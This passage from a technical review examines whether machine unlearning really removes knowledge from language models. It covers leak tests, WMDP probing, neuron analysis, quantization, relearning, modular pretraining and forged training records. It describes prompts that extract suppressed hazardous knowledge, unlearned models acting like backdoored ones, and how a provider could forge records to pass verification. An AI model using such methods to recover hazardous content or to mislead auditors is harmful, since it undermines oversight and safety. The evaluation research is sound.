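| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect benchmark score, yet about three quarters of its answers counted as leaks. The last row shows what the paper calls the "unprotected base model", presumably the trained model before any unlearning. Out of 320 answers, NPO had 47 fewer leaks than that model, and RMU only 10 fewer.

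Questions worded to claim authority or to look like instructions from the system had the highest average leak rate, at about 87%. Role-play and unfinished text each averaged 80%. Rewordings averaged 70%, but their rates varied widely. Multiple-choice versions leaked 45% to 70% of the time, depending on the method, and direct requests for the answer leaked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Since even direct requests leaked this often, clever wording can't explain most of the difference from the benchmark score.

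Part of the contrast comes from comparing two different measures. Forget Quality measures whether the model's preferences among given answers resemble a retrained model's, while the leak rate measures how often the model writes out something close to the right answer. The paper does not report a leak rate, scored by the same judge, for ordinary English questions asked once, so its results don't show how much of the leakage the pressure caused.

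As a p-value, Forget Quality also depends on the number of questions. When it is well below 1,

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

where n is the number of questions and D is the widest gap between the two models' score distributions, from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.2 gives a score of about 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.0007 with 200. SPUL's scores for 2, 10 and 20 authors were 0.266, 0.006 and 0.001. Gupta and colleagues read the fall as a sign that the method breaks down on larger forget sets, and they left both prompt-based methods out of the leakage test because of it. But the formula gives gaps of about 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14, so SPUL's match with the retrained model may have improved slightly while its score collapsed. The high scores are more solid. NPO's 0.942 with 400 questions implies a gap of less than 0.04.

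The biggest weakness is that the paper doesn't report a leak rate for a model that never learned about these authors. Some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example of a leak, the model correctly answered that an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Another leak it counted was an author's gender. The procedure also retried failed questions, which gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

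Other answers are very hard to explain as guesses. After unlearning with AltPO, the model still named the literary prize that one invented author had won. After NPO, it exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence about an author's parents. The weights clearly still held some of the information, but the rates in the table probably overstate how much.

The automatic judge added errors in both directions. A human who did not know its verdicts checked ten answers and agreed with it on seven. In one disagreement, the model had invented the wrong occupations for an author's parents, and the judge scored the answer 0.739, far above the threshold for a leak. In another, the model revealed the right answer, but the judge scored it 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers chose the ten examples to cover a range of cases, so the 70% agreement is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

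They also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any pressure. Only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, with 10% in German and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Here an answer counted as a leak if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer. If the model replied in Hindi and the reference was in English, the overlap would have been close to zero whatever the reply contained. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that translation doesn't bring out the information.

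Other results suggest that the standard scores still help to compare methods. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, also tested models with paraphrased and altered TOFU questions, using five random seeds. It reports that the methods ranked in the same order as on the standard measures. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between methods, but a regulator needs to know how much a particular model still reveals.

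Fictional biographies may also be an easy test of unlearning, because the model learned them only in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger tried to recover removed facts by briefly training a model on related ones. They suggest that tests on facts learned in an extra round of training may overstate how robust unlearning is.

### Picking a letter and recognising an answer

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and filtered out sensitive details before releasing it. A model without the relevant knowledge should get about 25% of the questions right.

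In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, used the 1,987-question cybersecurity part of WMDP to test models that other researchers had already put through unlearning. They tested 23 public models, according to the news site Infobae. On the standard version of the test, accuracy fell toward chance while general performance held up.

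They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The two measurements can disagree because they require different steps from the model. In the standard version, the model reads the question and four options, works out which option is right, matches it to its letter and produces that letter. Damage to any of these steps can reduce the score to 25%. In the other version, the tester puts each answer after the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to its words, so the model doesn't have to choose an option or match it to a letter.

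The text version also adds up evidence over many words. Suppose a damaged model gives each letter a probability of about 25%, so that its choice is close to random, but still gives the words of the right answer an average probability of 0.30 and those of the best wrong answer 0.22. Over ten words, that small preference makes the right answer about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, since (0.30/0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 22.

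However, a model may rank the right answer first among four options and still never produce it. All four may be extremely improbable, and the model may write something else entirely when someone asks the question normally. Wrong options are also sometimes implausible on their face, so a model that had never seen the relevant texts would probably rank the right answer first on more than 25% of questions. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can say how much of the result in the 14 models reflects retained knowledge.

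The practical danger is also unknown. The study covered public research models and none of Anthropic's commercial systems. According to Infobae, the study did not measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Inc. Russia, a business news site, says the results apply only to the methods and models tested and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Looking for what remains inside

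A verifier with access to the weights can look for the information directly. Shone and Dunlap did this by comparing neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron in a language model computes a number, its activation, from its input, then multiplies a fixed list of values by that number and adds the result to the signal passing through the model's layers.

Researchers found that the models with the best standard scores behaved much as if they had a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular kind of input. According to Infobae, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning but stayed weak on other text. The extra activity added noise that disrupted how the models calculated their answers.

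After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the model instead seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR. These methods also damaged the model's handling of text unrelated to cybersecurity.

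In a few of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. However, each neuron has thousands of weights, so the reset could have copied the missing information back from the original model.

Another experiment is harder to explain in that way. Unlearning had shifted the internal signals for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When researchers removed only that shift for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. Subtracting one direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

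Information can also survive in a form that simpler inspections miss. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a tiny network that compresses 16 numbers into 4 and reconstructs them. Each input number represents a feature that is either present or absent, so the researchers knew exactly what the network should output. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature while still reconstructing the other 15.

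The main measure was the AUC for telling inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance. After training, the AUC in the main set of 100 networks was 0.505, so the feature seemed to be gone. The researchers then reset one parameter, the bias, which sets how strong a signal must be before the output reacts, and the AUC rose to 0.815. In a matched group of 30 networks, the AUC had been 0.853 before suppression.

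They also tried a change that only made the output larger, and the AUC fell to 0.159 because the output reacted more to inputs without the feature. A larger output therefore doesn't prove that information was recovered. The judge in the TOFU study similarly miscounted confidently invented answers as leaks. A verifier has to check a model's output both on the forgotten material and where there was nothing to forget.

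The bias reset stopped working once the researchers let the compressing part of the network change too, with an AUC of 0.501 after the reset. They also trained probes, which are separate classifiers that try to detect the feature from the network's internal numbers. A linear probe scored 0.511, which would normally suggest that the information had gone. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. When the researchers added a little noise to the internal numbers, the flexible probe also fell to chance, at 0.502.

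The feature was therefore partly removed, leaving a signal that was weaker and easier to disturb but still detectable with the right tool. Samanta and colleagues say their results do not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. Their network had four internal numbers, and they knew in advance which feature to look for. An auditor of a language model has to choose a probe for information spread across many layers, and if the probe finds nothing, the auditor may just have chosen a poor one.

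A probe that finds the information can also mislead. A model that never saw a particular hacking manual may still hold much of its content, because it learned about networks and operating systems elsewhere. For an erasure request, the auditor would need to run the same probe on models retrained without the data and look for a difference. This again requires at least one full training run. Inspecting a model's internals also requires the provider to hand over the weights of the model it really uses.

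### How much a low score is worth

A low score shows that the model, in its current state, rarely gives the information when asked in the tested form. This is useful because it makes the information harder to get for people who ask in ordinary ways. A low score does not show that the model has lost the information, because a model that only suppresses it can also score low.

A pass is weaker evidence of removal when models that only suppress the information often pass too. Suppose that half of all models submitted for testing have lost the information and the other half only suppress it. If 95% of the first group and 80% of the second pass, a pass raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 54%. Suppose the verifier then adds a test with other kinds of questions, and 95% of the first group and 10% of the second pass it. If the two results are independent within each group, passing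 both tests raises the probability to 92%.

The extra test works only if its questions differ from those the provider prepared for, so the verifier should keep some forms of question secret until the test. They should also try every form on the original model, because if a form can't bring out the information before unlearning, its failure afterwards isn't evidence that unlearning worked. Any retrained models should get the same questions and the same number of retries.

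*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports such a measure alongside the usual WMDP score. It is the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of questioning methods achieves. Luck can raise this figure, but only slightly if the tester compares scores on the whole test. On 1,987 four-choice questions, guessing gives 25% on average with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the best of 20 independent attempts would average about 27%. Counting a question as known if any of the 20 attempts got it right would be a serious error, because a guesser would then score over 99%.

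Better tests may also make successful unlearning look rarer. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a method that really erased hazardous knowledge might do poorly on today's benchmarks, because that knowledge is connected to other subjects and removing it would damage them too. Current benchmarks reward methods that keep general performance high, so they may favour methods that suppress knowledge rather than erase it. Shone and Dunlap suggest instead that hazardous information be kept separate right from the start of training.

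## When the model is changed after it passes

A test of unlearning examines one set of weights, but providers usually change those weights afterward. They compress a model to make it cheaper to run, edit it again when the next deletion request arrives, and train it further on new data. Any of these changes can unintentionally bring back information that unlearning had only suppressed. A model retrained without the forget set carries much less risk, because its weights never held that information.

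### Compression

Developers often store a trained language model at lower precision, rounding each 16-bit weight to the nearest value that 8 or 4 bits can represent. Four bits can represent only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how this rounding affects unlearning, using MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter novels.

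They applied gradient ascent and NPO. To protect the model's other abilities, they combined each method with either further training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The table gives their knowledge score for the news articles, which measures how much the model's answers about the forgotten articles overlap with the correct answers.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
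|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO, retain training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

Rounding to 8 bits had little effect, but rounding to 4 bits brought all four unlearned models close to the original. Two more refined 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same result. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without a safeguard scored zero throughout, but only because the unlearning had ruined it, and it also scored zero on the retained articles.

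Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise in the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the model retains, from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits. Averaging their published scores for both forget sets gives about 23% and 86% if the 4-bit results are divided by the original model's score at 4 bits. If they are divided by its score at full precision, the second figure is only about 62%. This choice of baseline also explains why a later paper gives a much lower number for the same experiment. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles, which matches the scores for word-for-word reproduction divided by the original's score at full precision.

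These percentages need a baseline above zero, because a retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it never saw. A fairer scale runs from the retrained model's score at 4 bits (36.0) to the original model's score at 4 bits (54.4). On that scale, the four unlearned models recovered between 77% and 96% of the difference. For word-for-word reproduction of Harry Potter, three of the four recovered 73% to 86%, while gradient ascent with retain training recovered only 6%. Apart from that one result, the effect in this experiment is real and large.

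The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer is that rounding discards small changes. Permitted values lie a fixed step apart, and the step for N bits is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change vanishes. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, and the change survives.

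*QUAIL* (2026) describes the permitted values as buckets, and a weight near the edge of its bucket can still move to a new one. If weights are spread evenly within their buckets, a change of 3 moves about 12% of them at 4 bits. The other 88% end up with the same values as in the quantized original model. Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly because researchers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. The highest learning rate in MUSE is 0.00001, while Llama 3's developers trained its 8-billion-parameter version at up to 0.0003.

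Wang, Deng and colleagues argue instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of low forgetting loss, so almost any small disturbance pushes it out. They visualised the loss around an unlearned model and found it much steeper for the forget set than for the retain set.

Both causes may operate, but the first better explains the scores on retained articles. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the original model's score on those articles from 55.2 to 48.2. The four unlearned models scored between 23.1 and 38.6 before rounding and between 45.8 and 48.8 after it. A return to roughly the original weights would repair the damage from unlearning in this way, but an arbitrary disturbance probably would not.

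### Attempts to make forgetting survive compression

If unlearning changes the weights too little, a provider can make larger changes. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, updated only the modules most relevant to the forget set. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books by gradient ascent with retain training, this lowered the 4-bit score for word-for-word reproduction from 17.9 to 0. But the model's score on a truthfulness test also fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on factual questions from 6.7 to 0.

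The remedy of Wang, Deng and colleagues simulates rounding during unlearning on the weights where forgetting is most fragile, and freezes the layers that matter least to forgetting. With the four methods in the table, the 4-bit knowledge score for the forgotten news articles fell to between 28.3 and 34.3, a little below the retrained model's 36.0. The scores on retained articles were 31.6 to 38.9, against 46.5 for the retrained model, so the unlearned models still lost a good deal of knowledge they should have kept.

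*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning through adapters, small add-on matrices that developers train while the main weights stay fixed. But rounding the adapters themselves can restore some of the forgotten answers. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained adapters to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget invented authors from TOFU, then simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits. Rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2% when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% when it was a variant that also trains on retained data.

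When they merged the adapters into the main weights and stored the whole model at 4 bits with a standard tool, the forgotten content did not return. At 8 bits it partly returned for two of the methods, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Khan and Sohel's simulated 8-bit results are also hard to trust, because accuracy on the forgotten questions was 0% even for methods that had failed to unlearn and still scored around 60% before rounding. The simulation was probably damaging the models.

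Khan and Sohel also show that chance can decide whether a model passes. In their test, a model passed if its accuracy on the forgotten questions was at most 5% at every precision. One method, SalUn, scored 4.4%, 5.5% and 5.6% at 4 bits with three different random seeds, so it passed once and failed twice. Their own method passed with all three seeds, but its accuracy on the retained questions was about 5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent. They present it as proof that a model can pass, not as a method to deploy.

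Newer methods have done better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) includes the right control, a retrained model rounded in the same way. At 4 bits, the method's knowledge score on the news articles rose 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the rounded retrained model's 35.4. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, though 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful.

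A low score after compression can mislead in the other direction. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that 4-bit rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its overlap with the correct answer regardless of how much of the knowledge remains. A verifier therefore needs to check the model's performance on retained material at the same precision. Verifiers should test the version that users will get. If the provider publishes the weights, they also need to test lower precisions, because anyone can round the weights.

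### Later edits

A provider that edits its model for each deletion request will change it repeatedly as requests arrive. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested whether earlier removals last through later edits. Schessl used a published method that calculates, from a few example sentences, which component of the weights carries a fact and then subtracts part of that component. Three facts were removed in turn from each of three small models: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. After each removal, Schessl measured the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact.

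The clearest result came from Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the correct answer, so it converts directly into a typical probability per token.

| State of Qwen2-0.5B | Loss on the Eiffel Tower fact | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.05 | 95% |
| After removing the Eiffel Tower fact | 8.91 | 0.01% |
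| After also removing the Colosseum fact | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| After also removing the insulin fact | 4.85 | 0.8% |

Nobody edited the Eiffel Tower fact again after the first edit, yet each token of the answer became about 58 times as likely. The right answer was still so unlikely that a user who asked the question would almost certainly not have received it. This partial return would matter most to someone who samples many answers or trains the model further.

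In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the erased fact first rose further, then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 when Schessl removed the insulin fact. The effect was weak in TinyLlama-1.1B, where the loss changed by only about 0.3 in either direction. That model's loss was 6.03 before any edit, so it had barely learned the fact and there was little to restore.

Deleting facts also damaged others. In Qwen3-0.6B, Schessl removed the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders. The loss on the Colosseum fact, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. The order of deletion requests affects what the model retains, much as the order of training stages affects how well unlearning works.

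The evidence is limited to six facts, with one test sentence for each, and models with at most 1.1 billion parameters. Schessl ran each calculation once and did not vary any seeds. The edits also badly damaged Qwen2-0.5B. In one version of the experiment, removing the Colosseum fact raised that model's loss on the insulin fact from 2.2 to 15.2. Some of the apparent return of removed facts may therefore be general disturbance to the model. Applying the same later edits to a model that never knew where the Eiffel Tower is would help tell the two apart, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

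Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a verified removal stays verified. Schessl concludes that a provider must repeat the verification after every later edit, unless the editing method has a guarantee that covers sequences of edits. Repeating the test may be feasible if it takes little compute, but a test that depends on freshly retrained models would take more compute than the edits themselves.

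### Further training and the relearning test

Providers also train models on new data, and customers often fine-tune them, which means briefly training a finished model for their own purposes. Such training can undo unlearning even when the data are harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, benign data, and attributes this to syntax.

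*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation of how later training can undo unlearning, based on networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. The researchers erased one simple rule from a network, trained it on unrelated rules, and compared the direction in which the weights moved with the direction of the erasure. The two lay almost exactly along the same line, so the new training mostly reversed the erasure instead of rebuilding the rule in a different way.

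The relearning test measures this weakness. In its simplest form, the verifier trains the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* reports a test of this kind, in which the unlearning achieved by its own method and by its closest competitor weakened after a single pass through the data. But this form of the test can't show whether a model had kept the answers, because training on them would teach them to the model either way.

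*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a version of the test designed to avoid this problem. The facts to be forgotten are split at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V. The provider unlearns both, then the tester trains the model on T and asks it about V. If the facts are independent of one another, T contains no information about V, so if the model does better than guessing, its knowledge of V must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

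Independence is a strict requirement. Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which general knowledge can't settle, though it rules out most other years. Under their definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the final weights carry no information about which answer was true. The weights would then have been the same, apart from chance, if the WHO had been founded in 1949.

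They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on historical dates, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Each run trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. They tried gradient ascent combined with retain training, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and summarised the results as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

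Among settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gets 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 36% (25/70). Corrected for guessing, 88% would become 81%, which is still a poor result for the methods.

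Those results are from 2024, and newer methods resist relearning better in some cases. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses a relearning test based on Deeb and Roger's. The researchers argue that earlier methods overlook the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. They add a step that finds the components shared by the embeddings of tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "wand" and subtracts them. This step changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

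They tried to erase 18 concepts, ranging from Harry Potter to the Second World War, then fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. Llama 3.1 8B models treated with earlier methods returned to between 70% and 76% accuracy on four-option questions. The best combination with the new addition scored 29% before the fine-tuning and 35% after it. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the model also became less accurate on neighbouring topics. Some of the regained accuracy may have come from the fine-tuning paragraphs themselves, which would make the true recovery smaller for every method.

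### When the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised that doubt as a general objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have seen TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors and tested it on held-out questions that should have been unrelated. Accuracy improved significantly, apparently because the model had learned patterns in how the correct options look. A verifier who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would have concluded that the knowledge had survived.

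The result of a relearning test also depended on the data format and the scoring method, which are unrelated to the knowledge left in the model. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. After relearning, unlearned models recovered roughly their original accuracy on the biology part of WMDP when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but recovery was much weaker when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly after unlearning with NPO.

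Tests that only send prompts can also teach the model the answers. Some use a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that brings out the forgotten answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that 55% accuracy on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions takes about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the string could hold enough information, since a search that uses fewer than ten questions has no direct access to the answers to the rest. So they also overfitted one copy of a small Llama model to the test questions and searched for a string that worked on that copy. Placing this string before the questions raised the untouched model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

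Recovery alone therefore can't show that knowledge survived. To check, the verifier puts a control model that never saw the forget set, ideally a retrained one, through exactly the same relearning. The control's gains come from the relearning itself, so only the unlearned model's gains beyond those are evidence of what unlearning left behind.

Suppose that, after relearning, the unlearned model scores 62% and the original scores 72%. The recovery rate is 62 / 72, or 86%, whatever the control scores. If the control scores 30%, the unlearned model has kept (62 − 30) / (72 − 30), or 76%, of the advantage from having seen the data. If the control scores 58%, it has kept (62 − 58) / (72 − 58), or 29%.

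Deeb and Roger had stated the underlying condition, that training on T must not help a model that saw neither part. They checked it with randomly generated birthdays, and for their other data they reduced the overlap between questions. The Phi-1.5 experiment shows that TOFU fails this condition, but that doesn't mean historical dates fail it too. Their main finding probably stands, though a control in every experiment would have made it easier to defend.

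Lee and colleagues included the control when they compared 20 measures of unlearning. They trained unlearned and retrained models for one pass on the forget set and recorded how much each measure changed. A measure scored the maximum of 1 only if it changed equally for both. The measure of overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones scored 0.20 on average, the score a measure gets when one model gains about nine times as much as the other. The larger gain was presumably the unlearned model's, so new learning during that pass would not fully explain its recovery.

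If a retrained control is too expensive, a verifier can use an older model instead, as Feng and colleagues did, or plant random facts that no model could guess. Neither method exactly reproduces the model under test. Feng and colleagues also recommend that testers set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may put into the model.

### Building removable parts into the model

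Relearning succeeds because training spreads information across the weights, and developers then try to find and remove it. They can instead confine the information during training to parts of the model that they can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this approach called GRAM. The work comes mostly from AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

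GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology modules predict the next token together. The virology modules always learn from the result, but the general weights learn from it only with a probability that the developer sets. The main experiment used 0.5, so some knowledge of virology still reached the general weights. After training, the developer deletes the virology modules or leaves them in place for a vetted laboratory.

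The experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model without data on that subject. They also tested MaxEnt, which unlearns a subject after training by making the model's predictions on it as uncertain as possible.

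They then fine-tuned every model on the same 512 text sequences per subject, about half a million tokens. The filtered model is the control needed to address Feng and colleagues' objection, since it never saw the subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that GRAM resisted relearning "about as well as data filtering did". The model treated with MaxEnt recovered to nearly the performance of a model trained on everything, so most of its knowledge of the subject must have survived.

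GRAM even did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. Roland and colleagues measure performance as the share of the full training run that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, so a lower score on a deleted subject is better. GRAM scored 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. The filtered model had learned the subject from unlabelled text left in its training data. In GRAM, much of what the model learned from such text apparently collected in the modules that already specialised in the subject.

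Otherwise, GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it needs fewer training runs. One run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, while filtering would need a run for each. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training. If a person asks years later for their records to be removed, GRAM can't do it unless those records happen to be in a separate module.

The experiments covered models with up to 5 billion parameters, with single runs at the two largest sizes, and measured only how well the models predict text. Resistance to relearning, relative to a model trained on everything, improved with size, but the fine-tuning sample stayed the same while the original training data grew. With much more data, an attacker could partly teach the subject even to a filtered model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. After this first stage of training,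 developers normally add others that teach a model to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether those later stages would strengthen the separation or weaken it.

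## Whether training records can show that data was left out

The tests described so far examine a finished model to infer its history. A training record is a log of that history that a verifier can replay. A record that starts from random weights and has no forgotten examples in any batch can prove that the model never learned from the forget set, but only if nobody can produce such a record for a model that did.

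### How a verifier repeats the steps

Training records come from proof of learning, a technique that lets a developer show that they did the work of training a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) applied it to unlearning in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, mainly to explain why it cannot by itself show that data was left out.

A recorded step passes if repeating it produces a state within the tolerance τ of the next saved state and its batch shares no example with the forget set. The distance between the two states, called the replay error, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each parameter. If a million parameters are each off by 10⁻⁹, the replay error is 10⁻⁶. Every step starts from a saved state, so errors do not build up along the record, and the verifier can check the steps in any order.

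The record lists the batches, so the verifier does not have to reproduce the random shuffling set by the training seed. But the order in which the processor adds numbers can still change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1000, because 1000.4 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1000.8, which rounds to 1001.

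On a graphics processor (GPU), that order depends on the routine its software chooses. The software often picks a routine by timing several just before the calculation, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine. With no tolerance, a verifier would therefore reject most honest records made under ordinary settings. But a tolerance also weakens the evidence, because a successful replay shows only that the recorded batch could have produced the next state.

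### Why the weights do not determine the data

Thudi and colleagues start from the way developers usually train neural networks. At each step, the software calculates a gradient for every example in the batch, averages them and moves the weights by a small multiple of the average. Only the average affects the model, and very different batches can have the same average.

For example, a model with a single weight w predicts y as w · x. Its loss on an example is ½(w·x − y)², so the gradient is (w·x − y) · x. Batch A contains a forgotten example, and batch B does not.

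| Batch | Example (x, y) | Gradient at w = 1 | Gradient at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| A | (2, 0.5) | 3 | 2.2 |
| **A, average** | | **2** | **1.5** |
| B | (1, 3) | −2 | −2.2 |
| B | (3, 1) | 6 | 4.2 |
| **B, average** | | **2** | **1.0** |

With a learning rate of 0.1, both batches move the weight from 1 to 0.8. A provider who trained on batch A could therefore list batch B in the record, and replaying the step would give the same result. But the batches match only when the weight is 1. From 0.8, batch A moves the weight to 0.65 and batch B to 0.70. In a real network, the average gradients would also have to agree for thousands or billions of weights at once.

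Suppose every batch with a forgotten example has such a stand-in among the retained data. The same sequence of model states then has two valid records, one with the forget set and one without it. A provider forges by presenting the record without it. This is easier than faking ownership, because a thief who has only the finished model has to invent a whole record, while a provider already has a genuine one and needs to change only the steps that involve the forget set.

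Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot be a property of the weights. Many researchers had counted a model as unlearned if training on the retain set could have produced its weights. When a forged record exists, the original model meets this definition without any change, so the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned. The sequence of states leading to those weights has the same problem. A provider can therefore claim only to have run a particular algorithm, and an outsider has to be able to check that it did. The same applies to certified unlearning, because its proof also covers an algorithm.

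The argument is decisive against the definition based on possible weights, but less so against the one used for exact methods, which requires the whole distribution of models to match that of retraining. Honest retraining draws its batches at random, so it is extremely unlikely to produce a long series of batches that imitate the forget set. Thudi and colleagues reply that a provider could adjust how often it picks each batch until the distributions match. But that would no longer be ordinary retraining, so the procedure matters here too. Their definition of a valid record places no limits on the order of the data, though they note that later work could add some.

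They also prove that stand-ins exist under certain conditions. Two datasets must be random draws from the same source, and the provider must be free to choose the batch size b and to keep collecting data. The probability that a batch's update lies more than ε from the average update is at most

σ² / (b · ε²)

where σ² measures how widely the updates from single examples vary. As b grows, all batches produce nearly the same update, and any of them can stand in for any other. This works for every tolerance above zero, but the batch size needed for the guarantee grows with 1/ε². If σ is 0.01 and ε is 10⁻⁶, the limit drops to 1% only when a batch has ten billion examples. Smaller batches may also have stand-ins, but this proof can't show it, so whether forging is practical depends on experiments.

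### How small the forged errors were

In experiments on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues looked for batches that could replace those containing one forgotten image. They reported replay errors below 10⁻⁴. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶, not counting the error that hardware introduces. They described these results as initial.

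In their survey, Xue and colleagues repeat the figure of 10⁻⁶ and conclude that a forged record can easily pass. They don't mention that the figure was obtained with large batches, one forgotten example and a tiny network, and excludes hardware error. They also report that forged records from a later paper, *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reliably pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³. This is the error the verifier allows, not the size of the errors in the forged records.

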